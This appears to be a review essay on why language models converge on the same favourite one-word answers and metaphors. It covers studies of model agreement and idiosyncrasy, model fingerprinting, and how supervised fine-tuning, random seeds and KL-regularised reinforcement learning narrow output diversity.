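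Models that avoid the most common answer often choose the same alternative:

| Category | Most common answer | Runner-up | Runner-up's share of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | Edison | Tesla | 95% |
| Condiment | Ketchup | Mustard | 91% |
| Vegetable | Carrot | Broccoli | 83% |
| Fruit | Apple | Mango | 77% |

Models that don't answer apple usually answer mango, so Fable 5's choice of mango is less unusual than it first appears. A model's preference can be very stable and differ from its sibling's, yet still come from a short list of answers that nearly all models share.

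This makes it harder to tell whether related models answer alike, since two models may share an unusual answer only because both tend to pick runners-up. Parikh controlled for this by replacing each answer with a random one of about the same popularity. In the real data, 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the census had a relative as their nearest neighbour, compared with about 43 after the replacement. Related models therefore share particular rare answers, though the effect is modest. In a similar test, none of the 5,460 possible pairs stood out, probably because any two models share too few rare answers over 96 questions.

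People agree with each other much less than models do. Parikh compared the census with published lists in which American students named members of a category, counting only each student's first answer. Across the 20 shared categories, the top answer made up an average of 69% of the models' replies but only 36% of the students'. When listing trees, 31% of the students named "oak" first. The comparison is rough because the students wrote whole lists, and did so around 2004, but the difference is large and appears in 18 of the 20 categories.

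### Is there an artificial hivemind?

One-word answers could exaggerate agreement, since longer replies leave more room for variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied longer replies to 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They collected 50 replies per request from each model and reported detailed results for 25 models. To compare replies, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

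Replies from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of model-request combinations. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues call this repetition within models and similarity between them a hivemind.

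It is hard to know how similar two replies would be if they expressed different ideas. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired replies. But these pairs usually answer different requests, so they differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in ideas. In the current version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of the original replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Much of the similarity therefore comes from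 answering the same request in a similar style.

This criticism does not explain all of the effect. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The criticism also changes what the best-known example shows. Jiang and colleagues had described replies to a request for a metaphor about time as forming two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each reply compared time to. Of the 2,150 original replies they examined, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. In 750 new replies from 15 more recent models, 81% used a river. The replies therefore show very strong agreement on rivers and little sign of a second group. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so metaphors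 for most other topics would show less agreement.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar replies to each request, which came from about eight of the 25 models on average. If every model had its own separate set of replies, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote a reply. Eight is between these two figures, so the models overlap but remain partly distinguishable.

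Neither study has a matched set of human replies. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so they might converge on that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies but suspected that language models had written most of them. Parikh's census doesn't need a similarity threshold because it matches words exactly. Its comparison with students suggests that models agree more than people do, at least on simple categories.

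### Dividing the variation

Agreement and individuality can both be large, so it helps to measure them together. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open models to rate about 107,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive a word is or how masculine or feminine it seems. Each model rated each word five times per scale, which produced 74.9 million ratings in total. They then split each rating into five parts:

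$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the $k$-th rating of word $i$ by model $j$, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The trait $\tau_i$ is the deviation from that mean that the models share for word $i$. The bias $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s tendency to rate all words high or low. The idiosyncrasy $\iota_{ij}$ is model $j$'s remaining deviation on word $i$ after trait and bias are removed, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is noise that varies between repetitions.

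Suppose the overall mean on the gender scale is 4, where 1 is very feminine and 7 is very masculine. The models' average rating for "guitar" is 0.6 above that mean, and one model's ratings are on average 0.2 higher than the others'. We would expect this model to rate "guitar" 4.8. If its rating averages 5.5 over many repetitions, its idiosyncrasy for "guitar" is 0.7. A model that rated every word much higher by the same amount would have a large bias but no idiosyncrasy.

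On average, the shared trait accounted for 32.1% of the variance, idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, and bias and noise for the remaining 51%. Of the variation that is both repeatable and specific to particular words, about a third is unique to individual models and two thirds is shared by all of them.

Idiosyncrasy varied by subject. It was 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is, 22.6% for how exciting it is, and 34.0% for its association with men or women. Similarly, models in the census agreed on trees but not on virtues.

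A model's idiosyncrasies on different scales are also related. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's idiosyncrasies on one scale from ratings on the other 13, using either the model's own ratings or another model's. The model's own ratings explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much of the variation as another model's did.

These figures are limited evidence about preferences because the models rated words rather than choosing between them. Each scale also had only one prompt, so some of the idiosyncrasy may be a reaction to its wording. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in other contexts or affect what models do. The ten models include two pairs of siblings, one from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and one from Alibaba's Qwen3, but Kriegmair and Wulff don't report whether siblings have similar idiosyncrasies.

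### Recognising a model by its prose

Kriegmair and Wulff developed their method partly in response to evidence that models can be identified from their replies. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models, versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, had written a reply. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

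Related models were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With only two sizes to distinguish, its accuracy ranged from 63.1% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models to 85.5% for the 14- and 72-billion-parameter models. Even models from the same family with similar training therefore write in detectably different ways.

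Kriegmair and Wulff object that the classifier mostly detects style, such as stock phrases and formatting, which is closer to the bias in their formula than to idiosyncrasy. A model that begins many replies with "certainly" is easy to recognise, but that habit doesn't help predict which cheese it would name.

Sun and colleagues' own tests partly support this objection. They altered the replies of the five chat models in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version:

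| Version of the replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bold text | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Using formatting alone, the classifier identifies which model wrote a text in almost three quarters of cases, and formatting is clearly a matter of style. But translation into Chinese replaces every English stock phrase and hardly reduces the accuracy, so the classifier must also use something about the content. That could be a preference for certain ideas or examples, or a habit of giving more detail. Summaries remove much of the detail, and accuracy falls sharply but stays well above 20%.

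A classifier can also reach high accuracy when models differ only slightly, because it needs just one reliable clue. If one of two models always used bullet points, a classifier could easily tell them apart even if they agreed on every tree and every fruit. The 97.1% accuracy is therefore good evidence that models are recognisable, but weak evidence that they have different preferences.

Sun and colleagues also found that shared training data can remove much of the difference. They fine-tuned two base models, from the Llama and Gemma families, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models apart with 96.5% accuracy before this training and 59.8% after it, where chance is 50%. In the opposite experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base, one on replies from Llama and the other on replies from Gemma. The classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

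### What models write about without a topic

A model's preference for a subject is easier to separate from its style when the prompt doesn't supply a subject. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models from four families short openings to continue, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." Each model wrote 16,000 texts, and another model labelled the texts by subject.

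Every family covered a wide range of subjects, but in different proportions:

- GPT-OSS wrote about programming in 27.1% of its texts and mathematics in 24.6%. The two subjects together made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's.
- Llama wrote more about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%).
- DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.
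- Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

The model families also differed within the same subject. When the subject was programming, GPT-OSS tended to write about designing algorithms, Llama and Qwen about Python, and DeepSeek about Fortran, a much older language. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, but only 27.6% of Llama's.

One possible problem is that GPT-OSS 120B, the model that labelled the subjects, belongs to one of the four families. Kwon and Zou repeated the labelling with other models, and the main findings held. The results also pool all the models in each family, so they are better evidence of differences between families than of differences between models within a family.

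A more important limit is that Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the markers that normally identify the user's message and prompt the model to reply. With the template, the models often responded to the same openings by asking what the user wanted to discuss. The results therefore show which subjects these models tend to write about when they continue a text, and an assistant built on the same weights may never bring up those subjects in a conversation.

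## What the base model already favours, and how supervised fine-tuning picks from it

A base model learns to continue text of every kind, from exam papers to chat logs, and the same question can appear in many of them. The answer it favours depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles, so one base model can favour many different answers to the same question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes most of that dependence. Two related assistants may favour different answers because their base models did, or because fine-tuning selected different answers from the same base model.

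### A base model's favourite changes with the wording

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave three base models the opening of a metaphor about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and had each model finish it 100 times. Given the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the opening began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chat assistant's reply might, 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river.

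Putting three other metaphors before the opening could have a similar effect, but it depended on how familiar they were:

| Metaphors placed before the opening | River | Thief | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three common ones | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| One common, one less conventional, one implausible | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Three less conventional ones | 27% | 2% | 71% |

The models did more than copy the images in these examples. Common metaphors seem to signal that the next metaphor in the text will also be common. Theme also mattered, since examples about tides, storms and droughts led to more metaphors about mist, seeds and fog.

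Base models from different developers also have different favourites under identical wording. These were the most common images after the assistant-style opening:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
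| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The three models agree on doubt and language, and their images for hope are closely related. They differ on nostalgia, and Llama differs from the other two on time. Some of the agreement and difference that people notice among chat assistants therefore exists before any post-training. However, developers may include instruction-style examples in pretraining text. Fortier and colleagues suspect this of Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others to become repetitive.

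### Fine-tuning settles on one distribution

*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) tracks how models go from many favourites to one over the stages of training. It uses 15 tasks that ask for a random choice, such as a digit, a prime number under 50 or the roll of a die. The models tested were OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each was tested at four checkpoints: the base model and the versions after SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning.

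The researchers wrote 100 openings for the model's reply, ranging from "Answer:" to "Beep boop! Computing... The answer is". They sampled continuations of each opening until they had 2,000 valid answers, which gave about 100 preference distributions per task and checkpoint.

In the base models, these distributions varied widely with the opening. When the task was to give a random digit, one opening produced a clear peak at 7 and another produced mostly 1s. After SFT, the distributions were nearly the same across openings, and they were close to one that the base model had already produced.

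Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid that crystallises around a small seed, so they call that base distribution the seed distribution. It has nothing to do with the random seed that sets a model's initial weights. To find it, they measured the distance between two distributions $x$ and $y$ over $n$ possible answers as the mean squared difference:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

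If $B$ is the set of distributions from the base model and $S$ the set from the SFT model, the seed is the member of $B$ with the smallest average distance to the members of $S$:

$$x_{\text{seed}} = \arg\min_{x \in B} \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S}\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)$$

Some base distribution is always the closest, so finding one proves nothing. The distance ratio therefore compares how far the SFT distributions stray from the seed with how far the base distributions do:

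$$r_d = \frac{\max_{y \in S}\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}},y)}{\max_{x \in B}\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}},x)}$$

Suppose three openings lead a base model to answer "heads" 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and 88%, 90% and 92% of the time after SFT. The seed is the 90% distribution. The farthest SFT distribution is $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ away from it and the farthest base distribution is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so the ratio is 0.0025. If SFT had changed nothing, the ratio would be 1.

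In both pipelines, the ratio averaged over the 15 tasks fell steeply at SFT. Later training mostly made the seed's leading answers even more likely. On the task of picking a number from 1 to 500, the ratio also fell, but the seed's leading answers lost probability. With 2,000 draws over 500 numbers, each number comes up only four times on average, so the measured distributions for this task are noisy.

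A low ratio shows that the SFT distributions are close to each other and to one the base model could already produce, but not that fine-tuning selected that distribution, because training could reach a similar one in another way. The researchers also chose the seed from about 100 candidates after seeing the SFT results.

The account is also untested on the questions most like "Name a cheese". None of the 100 openings recovered a seed for random colour names or one-word metaphors about time, so Samanta and colleagues used the SFT model's average distribution instead. That average cannot show whether the base model had the same distribution before fine-tuning.

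### Why the seed explains agreement better than difference

A seed from one model family also fits another. Samanta and colleagues searched the distributions of OLMo 2's base model for the one closest to Tülu 3's average answers after SFT. They then followed Tülu 3 through its training, and its probability became concentrated on the OLMo 2 seed in the same pattern. They conclude that the choice of seed depends more on the task and on language data in general than on the particular model.

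They describe the borrowed seed as a prediction, but the search used Tülu 3's answers after SFT, so the match was found afterwards. They leave forecasting the seed from the base model alone to future work. The two pipelines may also be less independent than they look, because both come from the Allen Institute for AI and their fine-tuning data could overlap.

If the conclusion is right, it explains why so many assistants favour 7. Base models trained on similar text can produce similar distributions, and SFT then picks the same answer from each.

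The same reasoning makes it harder to explain why assistants with a common base differ, because SFT has the same distributions to pick from in each. The two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census share a base but differ in many of their favourites. If the task alone decided which distribution SFT settles on, their favourites would be the same. Something else must therefore affect the outcome, and the content of the fine-tuning examples is an obvious candidate.

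### How many examples it takes to install a favourite

Fortier and colleagues tested this candidate by changing the fine-tuning data. They began with the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 950 general question-and-answer examples that didn't involve writing metaphors. They added 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y", none of which used the five test topics or their usual images. After training, they asked the model for 100 metaphors on each test topic.

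Learning the format was enough to produce a favourite image for most topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Answers about hope varied more. The fine-tuning examples contained none of these images, so the associations must have come from pretraining.

The fine-tuned models' favourites did not always match the base model's, however. With the assistant-style opening, the same base had most often compared nostalgia to a time machine and language to a bridge. The OLMo 3 7B base mostly described time as a thief, but the sample replies that Fortier and colleagues print from its SFT, DPO and final versions all describe it as a river. A base model's favourite under one wording is a poor guide to the favourite after fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several strong associations, and that different prompts or fine-tuning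 data can bring out different ones.

In the next experiment, they added a single metaphor for each test topic, and its prompt was word for word the question they would later ask. They trained a separate model for each kind of image:

- When the example used the image that was already most common, that image made up 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the topic.
- When it used the sixth most common image, that image made up 1% to 12%.
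- When it used an implausible image from food, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt it.

The researchers used the version of the model from the fourteenth pass through the training data, so it had trained on the sandwich metaphor 14 times. It still did not use the metaphor when asked the same question.

These models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Fortier and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. The table gives the share of answers that used the leading image, with the starting share worked out from the changes they report:

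| Topic and leading image | No added example | One example of that image | One food example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

None of the food images appeared in any answer, but the food examples still reduced the leading image's share on every topic, by as much as 47 percentage points for nostalgia. An example can therefore weaken the existing favourite without replacing it.

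The researchers tested how repeating a time metaphor in the training data changed the result. The model learned the river metaphor from a single copy, but learned the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven. Seven copies are still less than 1% of a dataset of about a thousand examples.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one. This is too strong, because a few more copies did introduce one in their own repetition test. Plausible and implausible answers differ in how many examples fine-tuning needs to make them favourites.

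This is one way two assistants with the same base could develop different favourites. If one developer's data happen to contain a few more rivers and another's a few more photographs, the assistants could settle on different images, provided that both images are already plausible under the base. The effect also depends on the base. A thief was the sixth most common image for time in the fine-tuned Llama, and its share stayed at 12% or less after training on one example of it. OLMo 3's base already used the thief in 85% of its metaphors after the assistant-style opening, so the same example might have had a much larger effect there.

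Nobody knows how these counts scale to commercial fine-tuning sets, which can contain millions of examples. Seven copies among a thousand may correspond to thousands of copies in such a set or to far fewer. The experiments also cover only five topics and one base model with 8 billion weights.

### The census at each training stage

Parikh also put the census questions to checkpoints from each training stage of three open models. Each checkpoint answered every question 20 times. The table shows how often its answers matched the most common answer among the census's 105 models, and how much its own answers varied:

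| Pipeline | Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Matching answers | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| | Entropy, bits | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Matching answers | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| | Entropy, bits | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Matching answers | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| | Entropy, bits | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

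In every pipeline, SFT was the stage that most changed a model's agreement with other models and most reduced the variety of its answers. With only 20 answers per question, the entropy estimates for the base models, especially Tülu's, are probably too low, so the true drop in variety is probably larger than the measured one.

Part of this change comes from SFT teaching the model to answer at all, which is separate from its preferences. To compare preferences without requiring the model to follow an instruction, Parikh also took the most common census answers to each question, about six on average, and checked which one the model scored highest.

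The base models already ranked the most common answer first on 56% to 68% of the questions, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not raise this proportion. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it was 68% both before and after SFT. However, the most common answer's share of the probability across the six or so candidates rose from 44% to 58%. SFT made the model choose its top answer more consistently but did not bring its ranking closer to the other models'.

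The 68% could stay unchanged even if the model gained the common answer on some questions and lost it on others. On the remaining third, the base model ranked a different answer first, and these are the questions where one assistant is most likely to differ from the rest.

"Serendipity" was the census's most common reply to "Pick a word", but OLMo 3.1 32B's base model never gave it in 199 valid answers. It was the SFT version's most common answer, at 27 of 198 (14%). Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

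Parikh searched the fine-tuning data for "serendipity" and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples, or about one in 5,400. Some of these examples teach the model to use software tools, including an imaginary tool that returns a random word. It returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times. Another model wrote the tool's output, so the word may have come from that model's preferences.

This is the closest we have to a documented source for a favourite answer, but it is only a correlation. No one has trained the model without those examples to see whether the word disappears. The base model never gave the word in 199 answers, but that is compatible with a probability of up to 1.5%, so it may have favoured the word slightly, and SFT may have amplified that preference as it did with the river. OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B never gave the word in 50 tries at any stage. A 14% share would almost certainly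 have shown up, so not every SFT recipe produces this preference.

Fortier and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer replies. They gave the 100 open-ended requests from the hivemind study to OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models of two sizes each. After SFT, replies to the same request already had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.81, and later training stages raised it by at most 0.10. The requests that drew the most repetitive replies after SFT generally still did after the later stages. The researchers did not score the base models this way, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the repetition SFT added.

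### Word frequency does not pick the favourite

Word frequency doesn't seem to explain most of the models' preferences, though it would be the simplest explanation if much of the ranking is already in the base model. Parikh tested whether models favour the word they have seen most often, using a database of word frequencies drawn from many kinds of text. The test compared all the answers that any model in the census had given to each question. The most common answer was also the most frequent word in the database in only 14 of the 96 categories.

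When the models had to name a vegetable, they answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers, although "potato" is about three times as frequent in ordinary text. When Parikh ranked the 122 replies to "Pick a word" by frequency, "serendipity" came 113th.

Word frequency has some influence, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 between how frequent a word is and how many answers it received within its category. But the favourites averaged 63% of answers, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency. Fortier and colleagues likewise report, from a preliminary analysis, that frequency in pretraining text alone does not predict which metaphors a model converges on.

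The preferences could still come from the pretraining text, although these results rule out simple word counts as the explanation. A base model learns which word follows in a particular context. "Potato" may be frequent because of recipes, while "carrot" may be the usual example in lists of vegetables. Testing this would require counting how often the training text uses each word as an example of its category, which neither study did.

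### Different data, different amounts of narrowing

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three of the post-training recipes applied to the OLMo 3 7B base. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct models learned from a broader mixture of sources. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without SFT or DPO.

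The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories. They measured how different the replies were in meaning, using an embedding model, and expressed the result as a share of the base model's diversity:

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
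| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity during SFT, while Instruct lost much of its diversity during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, because solutions from only two models cover a narrower range than text from many sources.

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base, which complicates the comparison. That model had already lost most of its diversity, and Instruct's SFT restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Broader fine-tuning data can therefore make a model's answers more varied again, although some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a very repetitive model.

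On tasks with a right answer, a model's outputs also become less varied when it makes fewer mistakes, so a drop in diversity is weak evidence about preferences. Stories have no right answer, and on them the diversity score fell from 0.54 in the base model to about 0.20 in both Think and Instruct. A judging model preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's.

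Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the answers varied, not which answers the models favoured, so Think and Instruct could favour the same story or different ones. In related work, *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) shows only that text from different LoRA adaptations of a single base can still be told apart.

SFT does not have to narrow the answers at all. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They compared the chance that two answers from the model match with the chance that two people's answers match. If $p_i$ is the share of people who choose option $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it, the collision ratio is

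$$R = \frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If people split evenly between two options and the model chooses one of them 90% of the time, $R$ is $0.82/0.50 = 1.64$. A value of 1 means the model repeats itself as often as people agree with each other, and a value below 1 means it varies more than people do.

Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1, the human level, on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could move a model further from that level. Qwen3.5-2B started close to it, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before it fell. In a separate test on programming problems, two models initially wrote more varied solutions than people did, and the other two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

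Skobelev and colleagues explain this with a proof that the gap between the two matching probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. This divergence is a standard measure of how poorly one distribution predicts another, so the limit on the gap shrinks as fine-tuning makes the model better at predicting people's answers.

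SFT therefore pulls a model towards the distribution of its fine-tuning examples, if there are enough of them. A survey records thousands of people's answers to the same questions, but ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contain many different answers to one question, and the answers often come from a few teacher models. A model's preference among cheeses, for example, will therefore depend mainly on what the base model already favoured and on a few relevant examples.

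### What the random seed adds

Two models can also differ because of their random seeds, and this effect begins before training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 10,000 strings of random tokens to untrained models and recorded which token each model scored highest.

If predictions were spread evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token would receive about 0.002% of them. In one untrained model with 1.2 billion weights, a single token received 6.35%, and with another random seed, a different token received 10.2%. Li and colleagues trace this to the model's layers, which push the internal representations of all inputs in a common direction that the random weights determine. Tokens that match this direction score highly whatever the input. The effect varies greatly with the model's design, and in a small Llama-style model no token received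 more than 0.09%.

Training leaves only a faint trace of these early biases. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training, again on random tokens. For the tokens that the untrained model most strongly favoured or avoided, its probabilities correlated with the trained model's at about 0.006. This correlation was consistently above chance, so a statistical test could use it to match a model to its initial weights. The test also identified Code Llama as a descendant of Llama 2 after 500 billion tokens of further training. But such a small correlation on meaningless input gives no reason to think that initial weights decide an assistant's preferences, such as whether it names gouda or cheddar.

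The order of the training data may matter more than the initial weights. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens and had them continue the openings of web pages. They then used a classifier to identify, from token frequencies alone, which of three models had produced a text. Its accuracy was 38.0% when only the initial weights differed and 44.5% when the data order differed too, compared with 33.3% by chance. Changing only the data order gave about the same accuracy as changing both.

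These differences are small. A stronger classifier reached 46.1% accuracy on the three models with different seeds and 85.0% on six base models from different developers, where chance accuracy is 16.7%. Those six models differ in training data as well as design, so the comparison suggests that the random seed contributes much less than the developers' choices do. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers 50 pretraining runs of small models, also reports highly consistent training across seeds, apart from a few outliers.

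Averages of this kind can hide larger differences on single items. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) scored how strongly older models, which fill in blanks in a text, associated individual professions with men or women. Scores from models with different pretraining seeds correlated at only about 0.60. A model's lean towards "he" or "she" for a given profession is much more like a favourite answer than overall word frequency is. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that social biases emerge early in pretraining and then level off, so a bias that arises by chance early on may persist.

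The random seed also matters during fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models three times on the same instructions, with a different seed each time, and tested them for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Some biases were stable across seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averaging over the seeds recovered the overall pattern, so chance seems to have affected the strength of individual biases more than the general profile.

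None of these studies measured favourite answers. A direct experiment would fine-tune one base model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and ask each copy the same one-word questions many times. If the copies disagreed mainly where the base model found two answers almost equally likely, some of the differences between models fine-tuned from the same base would be due to chance rather than to any feature of the training data.

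## How preference optimisation and reinforcement learning narrow the answers

After supervised fine-tuning, a model has a distribution of answers to each question, and two models from the same base may have slightly different distributions. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning then reward some answers more than others. These stages usually narrow the answers less than supervised fine-tuning does, as the OLMo and Tülu checkpoints showed, but they can make a model almost always give an answer that was previously only slightly more likely than the others.

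Researchers call this concentration mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces the term to generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of model that often learned to produce only a few of the kinds of example in its training data. The best-known early example in a language model dates from 2022, when the pseudonymous writer janus applied the term to an OpenAI model that kept giving the same answers, and blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback. A later correction explained that OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning on that model, but had trained it by supervised fine-tuning, partly on answers that people had rated highly.

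### The reward and the penalty

In the standard method, a reward function gives every answer $y$ a score $R(y)$, and training raises the average score. A model that pursued the score alone could drift into text that scores well but makes little sense. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. If $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$, training tries to maximise

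$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Both sums run over the same answers with the same weights, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The lower half of the fraction is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, makes it one:

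$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. DPO is derived from this same optimum, although it doesn't use a separate reward model.

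For any two answers, $Z$ cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\times e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

The final odds are the starting odds multiplied by an exponential of the reward gap. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the multiplier depends on $\beta$ as follows:

| $\beta$ | Multiplier for a reward gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
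| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

The last value of $\beta$ is common, according to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). Much smaller reward gaps are also enough to create a strong favourite. A gap of $4.6\beta$, which is only 0.046 at $\beta = 0.01$, turns even odds into 99 to 1. A reward model will rarely give "gouda" and "cheddar" exactly the same score, even if nobody has any reason to rate one above the other.

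The strength of the penalty can also determine which answer is most likely. Suppose the reference model answers "cheddar" 60% of the time and "gouda" 20%, and gouda's reward is 0.05 higher. At the optimum, cheddar is still 1.8 times as likely as gouda when $\beta = 0.1$, but gouda is 4 times as likely as cheddar when $\beta = 0.02$. Two developers could therefore start from the same model and use the same reward, but end up with models that prefer different answers because they chose different values of $\beta$.

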